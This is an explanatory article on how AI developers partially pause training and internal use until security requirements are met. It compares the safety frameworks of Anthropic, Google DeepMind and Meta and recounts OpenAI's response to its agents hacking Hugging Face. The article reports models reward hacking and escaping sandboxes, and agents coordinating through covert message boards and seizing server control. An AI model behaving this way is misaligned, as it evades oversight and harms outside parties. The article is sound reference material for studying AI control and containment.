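# Partial pauses in frontier AI development: how developers stop some training and internal use until security requirements are met

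## What a partial pause stops and what it leaves running

In a partial pause, an AI developer temporarily stops some training, evaluation or internal use of models while continuing its other work. The practice became news in 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, each held back work on their newest systems after models under test had gained unauthorized access to outside computers. Both companies continued doing research but kept particular jobs switched off until those jobs met stricter conditions.

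A partial pause is possible because AI research runs as many separate jobs, such as a training run, an evaluation, or a session in which a model uses software tools to work on a task. By November 2026 OpenAI had a central system for stopping these jobs individually. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as covering every research job that gets output from a model, including data processing. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, each job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model checks that the job still has permission before producing any output for it. Once someone withdraws that permission, the job stops getting output within 35 seconds, while other jobs continue.

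### The stages of development

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing and code. At this stage the model has no tools and runs no commands, so there is little risk of it taking harmful actions. However, someone could steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and nobody has fully measured its abilities yet.

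Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts it towards whatever scores well. A task, its tools and its scoring rule together make up an RL environment. Many tasks require the model to write and run code, so the model is already acting on real computers during an RL run. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that this matters so early because a model in development may not yet have finished its safety and alignment training, which is meant to make it behave as intended.

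RL can also teach a model to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real RL environments that earlier runs or reviews had shown to be open to reward hacking. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack the systems around it. It misbehaved less before this training. Because Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws, the result shows what such flaws can do if they aren't filtered out, but it is little evidence of how an ordinary run turns out.

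Evaluation, the testing of what a model can do and how it behaves, is often unsafe because developers switch off safeguards to get an accurate measurement. A model that refuses every hacking task reveals little about its skill. Anthropic adds that cybersecurity evaluations favor persistence and inventive ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had concentrated their monitoring elsewhere. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists internal deployments and frontier RL runs as the workloads the company had considered riskiest, but it was during an evaluation in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic likewise concedes that its security push that spring had overlooked evaluations.

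RL and evaluation both depend on inference, which means running a model to produce outputs without changing its weights. Research clusters also use inference for routine work such as processing data. The danger of an inference job depends heavily on what the model can access. A model with a command line can do much more than the same model returning only text. OpenAI based its first restriction after the Hugging Face incident on this distinction, pausing frontier-model inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Pausing inference also stalls RL, because the run has no new attempts to learn from.

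In internal deployment, a developer's own staff use the model for practical work, before or without a public release. The model now runs outside the sandbox. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's safety policy, says employees can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. This wider access brings greater risks, including leaks of sensitive data. OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused access to one long-running model after limited internal use revealed failures that its existing tests had missed.

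Releasing a model gives outsiders access to it, including some who are malicious. For a model with strong hacking abilities, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes the risk that people misuse it from the risk that it takes unauthorized actions of its own. Only the second risk can arise without outside users, and OpenAI notes that it applies to internal development too. The case for stopping work before release rests largely on this second risk, together with the risk of theft. The second risk also explains why OpenAI's published safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets different requirements at two capability levels. At the "High" level, the developer must have safeguards against severe harm before it deploys a model. At "Critical", the higher level, it must also have them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

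### Other kinds of stop

News reports tend to call any interruption a pause. Several quite different measures go by that name.

A full halt ends all development of a model, or of every model, instead of stopping some jobs and letting others run. Under its safety framework, Meta "will stop development" if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, found conditions for halting development in eight and for halting deployment in nine.

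When a developer delays a release, the public waits, but the developer may go on training and using the model as before. One reason people confuse delays with pauses is that a pause can cause a delay. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra, the company's new model, was some weeks late partly because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and partly because OpenAI then took extra time over the safety of the launch. OpenAI's own account describes a narrower pause, in which the company stopped certain frontier training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and held back certain larger RL runs for longer.

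A rollback discards training that has already happened, while a pause leaves the model's weights unchanged until work resumes. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in an RL run for its model Mythos Preview, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it had picked up the behavior. A pause would have left that behavior in place. Pausing is better suited to faults outside the model, such as an insecure sandbox, which returning to an earlier checkpoint would not fix.

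Anthropic also froze changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month from April 2026 while engineers rebuilt the underlying software. During that month, reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults. A freeze stops people from making changes but need not stop any training runs, although Anthropic also required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before it could enter another training run.

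### Two meanings of "security requirement"

When a developer says that work will resume once it meets a security requirement, the phrase can refer to either of two problems.

Weight security keeps people from stealing the model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Containment guards against the model itself by limiting what it can reach or affect, through measures such as sandboxes and network restrictions.

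Weight security has a longer history in published policy than containment of models during development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks nine elements across twelve policies. Eleven of the policies include weight security, but containment is not one of the nine elements, although some policies, including Google DeepMind's, list misalignment as a risk. By August 2026, Anthropic was treating the two together, writing that it now had to deal with its own models hacking their way out of its systems as well as the usual danger of stolen weights.

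Some controls help with both weight security and containment. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which makes it harder for a thief to send the weights out and for a model to reach the internet. Cutting the number of accounts with standing access to the weights mainly defends against theft, while a sandbox around code that a model has written is mainly for containment. Strong weight security would not have prevented the incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, because they took place in a third party's test environment where someone had left internet access open by mistake. The pauses that summer were mostly about containment.

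### The gate

A gate is a point that a workload may pass only if it meets stated requirements. Under a partial pause, a workload runs only if its controls include everything required for the model's capability and the workload's access.

In symbols, let *c* be the capability level of the model and *a* the access of the workload, meaning what it can execute, read and connect to. Let R(*c*, *a*) be the set of controls that the developer requires for that combination, and K the set of controls that the workload actually has. The workload may run if and only if

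R(*c*, *a*) ⊆ K

or in words, if every required control is among those in place.

The notation is a simplification, but OpenAI's practice comes close to it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company writes that at each stage it judges whether its combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". Its monitoring rule of August 2026 depends on the same two variables. OpenAI required its new monitoring for RL training and evaluations that involved tools if the model was at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. On August 7 it concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that day that OpenAI would therefore pause internal activities that fell short of its stricter security requirements.

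A running job can therefore fail the gate even if nobody has changed the job. The developer may add to R. A new test may raise the estimate of *c*, as happened with Astra, or an incident may show that a control counted in K does not work. To resume the job, engineers can add the missing control, reduce the job's access, or give it a weaker model.

In this invented example, a developer has an older model and a newer, stronger one. It defines three controls: isolation (a sandbox around any code the model writes), a network cut-off (no route to the internet) and live monitoring (a system that watches the job and can stop it). Its original policy requires isolation for any job that runs model-written code and nothing for other jobs. Tests then show that the newer model is good at breaking into computers. The developer now requires all three controls wherever the newer model runs code, and leaves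 the rest of the policy unchanged.

| Workload (invented) | Model and access | Controls in place | Required before | Required after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | Future model, runs no code | None | None | None | Continues |
| RL run on coding tasks | Newer model, runs code | Isolation, monitoring | Isolation | All three | Stops: no network cut-off |
| Hacking evaluation | Newer model, runs code | All three | Isolation | All three | Continues |
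| Sorting of training data | Older model, text only | None | None | None | Continues |
| Coding assistant for staff | Newer model, runs code | Isolation | Isolation | All three | Stops: no network cut-off, no monitoring |

All five jobs met the original policy. Under the new one, two stop and three continue, without a manager ordering a general halt or listing jobs to stop. A nervous observer would not have expected the hacking evaluation to continue while the routine coding assistant stops. The RL run has to wait until its network access is cut off. Staff could restore the assistant the same afternoon by switching it to the older model, which only requires isolation.

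Suppose instead that the developer had kept its original policy, but engineers had found a hole in the sandbox. K would then no longer include isolation for any job. The RL run, the evaluation and the assistant would all fail the original requirement, and only the two jobs that run no code could continue.

Controls are seldom simply present or absent, so somebody has to judge whether a given sandbox is strong enough for a given model. The rule also doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought to write a requirement for. One response is to require a safety argument as well as the controls. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though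 OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration. According to CIOL, the company now requires an approved safety case for research jobs in which a model acts as an agent.

### Five questions to ask of a pause

The trigger is the first thing to establish about any partial pause, because an incident, a worrying test result and a defect found in routine review call for different repairs. Of the three, only the test result and the defect can come before any harm.

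Partial pauses also differ in which models, stages and kinds of access they cover. "OpenAI paused training" could mean anything from stopping one run to stopping all training at the company. The two-week pause of summer 2026 covered RL training on the latest models that OpenAI intended to deploy.

The work that continues during a partial pause matters because it carries risks too, and because it shows whether the developer put safety research or capability work first. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved paused jobs into more secure environments.

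The exit criterion is the condition that must hold before paused work resumes. A date is much weaker, because it arrives whether or not anyone has fixed the problem. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, described a pause governed by a condition, saying staff could not proceed with their workloads for "as long as it takes to get there". If a criterion is vague or the developer keeps it private, outsiders can't tell whether the work met it.

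At OpenAI, the safety, security and research teams on call are expected to pause a single suspicious job if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert about it was false. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership decides which safeguards a model needs by accepting or rejecting recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

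## Security conditions on training in the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Well before the pauses of 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had each published a policy on when they would hold back a model whose abilities required stronger safeguards than it had. In these policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, a developer sets out R, the list of required controls, before anyone knows which model will need them. The companies write the policies themselves and can revise them. Anthropic had revised its policy eight times by July 2026. Whether a framework would stop a training run often depends on small differences in wording, such as whether the company says it "will" or "may" pause.

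### Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023. In it, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. Each level sets the protections that a kind of model needs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its main model at the time, at ASL-2. It reserved ASL-3 for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. It defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

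Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build stronger models than it could protect. Scaling here included improving algorithms as well as adding computing power. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

The two halves of the promise addressed different risks. Deployment risks come from people using a model, and Anthropic's measures against them determined when it could release one. Containment risks come from merely possessing a model, and the measures against them determined when it could train one. Anthropic gave two examples of containment risk: someone steals a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction, or a model "autonomously escapes during internal use". Anthropic's use of "containment" therefore covered both weight security and containment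 in the narrower sense, which developers came to separate in 2026.

Anthropic's conditions for training an ASL-3 model mostly concerned theft. Anthropic expected that such a model would be unlikely to survive on its own in the real world, or to get past even simple security measures. It promised to log what ASL-3 models produced during internal work, including RL training, and to watch the logs for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". But it listed this promise under deployment, so it was not a condition for training.

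A pause also has to begin early enough, because a model may pass a dangerous level while testers are still working on an earlier copy of it. Anthropic addressed this with a buffer measured in effective compute, which is roughly the computation needed to reach a given level of performance without improvements in training methods. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed to have its tests give a warning sixfold below the dangerous level. If the warning comes at 1 unit and the dangerous level is 6, a model that just misses the warning in one round of tests can have reached at most 4 units by the next, which is still below the dangerous level.

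Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause. During a pause, staff would work on the missing security measures, and partners would keep the models they already had. This plan amounted to a partial pause, although Anthropic did not use the term.

As a narrow exception, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments if a competitor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not qualify. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that the dangers of other companies' language models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, a position it later gave up.

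### Comparing a model in training with a finished one

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on October 15, 2024, set out a procedure for keeping the promise. It defined capability thresholds and the safeguards a model needed once it reached them. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model with that ability needed the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects the weights from theft, and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which protects against misuse.

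Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested, meaning that it had either four times the effective compute or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model. If so, testers assessed the model comprehensively, using versions without the usual safety training and trying to draw out everything it could do. If Anthropic could not then make a convincing case that the model was still well below every threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision.

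A company that fails this test has a finished model that needs better security, and it may be training a stronger one. Anthropic wrote of the model in training, "If the pretraining model's capabilities are comparable or greater, we will pause training". The pause would last until Anthropic had put the ASL-3 Security Standard in place and established that it was sufficient for the new model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains the same clause, word for word, and Anthropic's list of changes for version 2.1 does not mention the clause.

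In a footnote, Anthropic defined "comparable or greater" as at least as much effective compute. Let E(*r*) be the effective compute of the finished model that requires the standard, and E(*n*) that of the new model in pretraining. Anthropic had to pause the new model when

E(*n*) / E(*r*) ≥ 1

and the security standard was not in place. Suppose a new run has used half as much raw computation as the finished model, but with methods three times as efficient. Its ratio is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it has to stop, even though it looks smaller on paper. A run with a ratio of 0.8 could continue for the time being.

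To continue training, Anthropic had to meet only the security standard, not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, so it could build a model that it was not yet allowed to release. This follows from the 2023 distinction between the risks of having a model and the risks of letting people use it.

Anthropic also had to protect the finished model. It could replace the required security measures with faster or simpler ones that gave the same level of assurance, such as storing the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights, though it thought this would rarely be necessary.

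The comparison required a finished model that Anthropic had already judged to need the standard, so it could not be used for the first model to reach a threshold. Another footnote partly covered this gap. If a model tested just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer "may" restrict further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 measures were ready, but was not required to.

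Effective compute is also a better measure of progress in pretraining than of later improvements. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no metric for gains from fine-tuning and similar methods, and measured elapsed time in months instead. A model might become much better at hacking during reinforcement learning without any change in the effective compute figure that would trigger the pause.

Anthropic had also dropped the sixfold buffer, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. On its web page of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists ways it had fallen short in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

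By May 2025 Anthropic had widened its exception for competitors. The example in 2023 had been a rogue state, but the exception now also covered a careless company at the frontier. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

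### ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic training to make weapons. Under Anthropic's procedure, this was enough to activate them, even though the company had not established that the model had this ability. Anthropic had written earlier that there might be "a substantial period" in which a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company could not exclude the risk to its satisfaction.

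Acting early imposes an unnecessary burden if the model turns out to be harmless, but waiting for proof would have left the weights less protected in the meantime. The uncertainty can last. More than nine months after the activation, and after running a randomized trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Under the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic has to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. The standard does not cover state programs that specifically target Anthropic, nor roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees working on security or related tasks to meet the standard.

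Some of the controls are public. The plan Anthropic published in October 2024 included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, granting that access only temporarily, letting company computers run only approved software, and planting fake model weights as a trap for intruders.

When the standard came into force, one of the main controls was a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. The limit slows theft because the weights of a large model are a very large file. A thief could copy a hypothetical one-terabyte file in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, during which somebody may notice. The limit is less useful against a model that has escaped its sandbox, because a model can do harm by sending a few short commands to another computer.

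Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the standard. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Previously, the standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The timing looks bad, since a company should not loosen a standard just before it has to meet it. Anthropic argued that weapons misuse becomes likely when large numbers of people have an unguarded model, and that a widely shared trick for bypassing its safeguards would lead to this more easily than a theft. Few employees could steal the weights in any case.

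This is a fair argument about weapons. But in the same note, Anthropic wrote that the danger from models able to automate entry-level AI research generally didn't depend on stolen weights. The danger was that AI systems would sabotage the company from inside, which securing the weights does not prevent. For such models, Anthropic also required a written case explaining how it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals.

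With ASL-3 security in place, the pretraining clause no longer stopped training at that level. The next requirement was ASL-4 security, which would have to withstand state-level attackers. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and Anthropic expected to require it for one that could substantially help a state weapons program. Anthropic had not yet defined the ASL-4 standard, but it had promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training any model that reached it.

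### What version 3.0 dropped

On February 24, 2026, before any model had required a decision on pausing for ASL-4, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, traces the commitment to pause from the first version through version 2.2.

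Version 3.0 removed the unconditional commitment and the comparison of models in pretraining. Anthropic kept the ASL label for its existing protections but stopped using it to list controls for future models, an approach it had found "overly rigid". Anthropic explains its reasons in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do, so a careful company that pauses alone may achieve little. If others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

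Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, must both approve the report. Anthropic must also set out what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

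Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that plausibly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, Anthropic will delay until its own measures are at least as good as theirs.

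In the situation between these two, several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case, although it made the rewrite because it feared that situation. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. The two duties are unlikely to stop many training runs, because each depends on evidence that rival companies have reason to keep private.

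Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected a model that could substantially help a state weapons program to need ASL-4 security, and it would have had to pause training on comparable models until that security was ready. Version 3.4 has a roughly similar threshold, for models that can stand in for the few world-class specialists able to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It only recommends that the industry adopt security against better-resourced attackers, so training can continue without it.

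Two other arguments for the change are stronger than competition. Protecting weights from the most capable states might take years, and a company that had promised to wait would have to stop training for that long or find a way out of its promise. The old commitment also put pressure on Anthropic's staff to find that a model fell just short of a threshold, because declaring it crossed would halt training. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. Such subjective judgments are easily biased when a lot depends on them, though nothing suggests that this one was dishonest. Crossing this threshold would have required a written case rather than a pause.

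Critics object that a promise to pause matters most when keeping it becomes difficult. The first company to drop such a promise gives its competitors an excuse to do the same, and if each company will stop only after the others have, none of them stops. A less careful company could also copy the new policy and publish uninformative reports. Anthropic's commitment already had an exception in case competitors were reckless. The company could have kept the commitment and publicly invoked the exception when needed, though it would then have had to tell governments that its own models were adding to a serious danger.

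Anthropic has kept much of that disclosure, and board approval is a real check. But version 2.2 required Anthropic to stop training above a threshold unless it met the standard or invoked the exception, whereas version 3.0 lets training continue unless Anthropic decides to stop it.

The later versions have not restored the commitment. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and the current wording adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports, version 3.3 revised the weapons threshold, and version 3.4 adjusted the definition of automated research and the rules on who sees the full reports. When Anthropic paused some of its work in the summer of 2026, it appears to have done so by choice rather than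 because its policy required it.

### Google DeepMind and RAND's security levels

Phrases such as "highly protected" do not specify how strong the protection must be. In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, published a five-level scale for the security of model weights. Each level describes the strongest attackers a developer could probably keep out.

| RAND security level | Attackers that the developer could probably stop |
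|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking organizations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organizations |

RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is similar to SL3 in the criminals it protects against, but it requires less protection against insiders because of the change in version 2.2. Anthropic now recommends SL4 to the industry for models that could help develop new chemical or biological weapons or automate research in key fields.

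Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties security levels from this scale to particular abilities. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. The framework calls for SL2 for models that reach the capability levels for weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that can greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that can automate it. The security levels are highest for AI research because a thief could use such a model to build even more dangerous ones.

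A developer can follow this scheme without ever pausing if it raises its security in time. Google DeepMind has weakened its commitment for cases where it doesn't. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, the company wrote that it would put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps, if a model reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready. In the second version, from February 2025, it wrote only that its response might include a hold. It added that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. A year later, Anthropic separated its plans from its recommendations for the same reason.

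Google DeepMind already reviewed the safety case for a model that had reached one of its critical levels before releasing it. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research. Such a review can keep employees from using a model widely, but it happens after the model has been trained.

The same version covers misalignment, in which a model works against its operators, as well as misuse. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), METR, the nonprofit that first proposed policies of this kind, lists five areas of risk for Google DeepMind: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. The RAND levels don't help much with misalignment, since they rank human attackers who are trying to get in.

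### Meta's critical threshold

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in 2025, has the plainest instruction to stop of the three frameworks. Meta starts with disasters it wants to prevent, then identifies the abilities that would make them possible. In one scenario, which METR quotes, small groups with low or moderate skill learn to carry out complex chemical and biological work. The others concern more advanced biological weapons and cyberattacks.

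A model at the critical level would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of these scenarios. If Meta cannot reduce the risk, it stops development, limits access to a small number of experts, and protects the model against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. A model at the high level, one step below, would significantly help with a scenario but would not make it possible by itself. Meta does not release such a model and limits access to a core research team, which can continue developing it. Meta may release a model that reaches only the moderate level.

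A model reaches Meta's critical level only if it would "uniquely" enable one of the scenarios. Suppose that another company has already released a free model that lets attackers carry out one of them. On a plain reading, a new Meta model with the same ability would not reach the critical level, and Meta could keep training. Meta's threshold itself therefore depends on what competitors have released, whereas Google DeepMind and Anthropic address competitors in separate passages.

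Meta's instruction also applies only if Meta judges that it cannot reduce the risk. The scenarios in Meta's framework all involve people misusing a model, so the framework contains no instruction for a model that causes harm on its own initiative.

### What each framework would stop

The wording matters most when a model passes a capability threshold during training before the required safeguards are ready, and when a model gets out of its sandbox during a test.

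| Framework | Training past a threshold | Release past a threshold | Escape from a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Must pause | Must delay | Named as a risk, but training conditions mostly concern theft |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0–2.2 (2024–2025) | Must pause if weight security is missing | Must withhold the model or use equivalent measures | No specific condition |
| Anthropic, versions 3.0–3.4 (2026) | Must delay in two situations, otherwise decides for itself | Same as for training | Decides for itself |
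| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | May pause | Reviews the safety case first | Misalignment covered, but no automatic stop |
| Meta (2025) | Must stop at the critical level if it cannot reduce the risk | Must not release at the high level | Not covered |

In METR's comparison of twelve companies, six had conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Naver, Amazon and xAI had them only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere for neither. METR counted conditions even if they left the company free to decide whether to halt. It also used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its count includes a commitment that Anthropic dropped two months later.

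Fewer policies cover the second situation. METR lists loss of control, misalignment or autonomous replication among the risks in four of the twelve policies, those of Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver and xAI. Of these, only Google DeepMind's and Magic's also include a condition for halting development. A model that escapes is dangerous even before its release, so delaying the release is not enough to prevent harm.

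Anthropic never made hacking ability a threshold, although it is the obvious warning sign that a model could escape. Version 2.2 of its framework listed cyber operations as an ability that needed further study and might require stronger safeguards. None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 covers hacking. Google DeepMind and Meta have cyber thresholds, but they defined them by the damage people could do with the model. OpenAI's Critical level, which requires safeguards during development, is closer to what the second situation calls for.

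The frameworks also increase the amount of risky testing. A developer has to draw out a model's full abilities to find out whether it has crossed a threshold, and seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include a commitment to do so. The closer a model came to a threshold, the more of these tests the developer would run. Anthropic's pause clause applied to training but not to the tests.

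## OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, July to August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI responded with several pauses that began and ended at different times. It had also paused and resumed the same kind of testing a few days before the break-in.

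### The restart of July 7

On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity inside its research environment. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They also saw agents leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

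Heavy use by the agents brought the server down late on July 4. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the paths it knew to be vulnerable, and restricted the requests agents could make. It restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. On July 8, agents reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw in the server, and by July 11 they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

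OpenAI had repaired the faults that its responders were treating as the problem, but it put the same research model back on the same evaluation, next to a rebuilt version of the same server. It had trained that model while agents were already exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The tasks also gave agents a reason to look for answers elsewhere. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident.

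Rebuilding the server incidentally erased the agents' messages, but by July 8 the agents had set up a new message board. The leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the old board or understand why it mattered. Other people at OpenAI had seen it, including a team that noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. Whoever approved the restart therefore lacked information that others at the company had. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

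In effect, OpenAI counted its network restrictions as working again because it had closed the known holes. This exit criterion is too weak for a capable model that is searching for a way around its restrictions, because the model can look for other holes, though it would be reasonable for an ordinary software bug. OpenAI had trained this model to be "highly persistent and diligent in its work", in the company's words as quoted by CyberScoop.

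A stronger criterion would have required testers to show that the model could not escape the repaired environment. Such a test might still have missed an unknown flaw. Removing the server would have worked even if nobody had found the flaw, and OpenAI did remove it from that environment after the break-in. The episode is weaker evidence about how long a stop should last, because another week spent on the same repairs would probably have made no difference.

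This account of the June and early July decisions relies on OpenAI's own statements. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the incident from outside, examined only July 7 to 13.

### Shutting down the models, July 19 to 29

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew of its part in it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems led to an investigation, which connected the two incidents on July 20.

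| Date | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| July 19 | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs in progress |
| July 20 | Blocked ExploitGym from running at all, and cut outbound network access for every workload in the affected research environment |
| By July 23 | Reported all workloads using the research model's family shut down, and locked its weights |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and inference related to the research model, and to models derived from it |
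| July 29 | Shut down another checkpoint from the same family |

OpenAI found a copy still in use six days after staff had reported that the whole family was shut down. It had no company-wide tool for stopping evaluations in July, but by late August it was developing one that would let responders find evaluations by type, task or agent and stop them all.

These measures dealt with one family of models. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI also imposed a much wider pause on inference runs that could execute code or reach the internet, whether or not they had anything to do with Hugging Face. The company has not given the exact date. Because the pause depended on what a workload could access, OpenAI did not first have to work out which other models might misbehave or which other servers had flaws.

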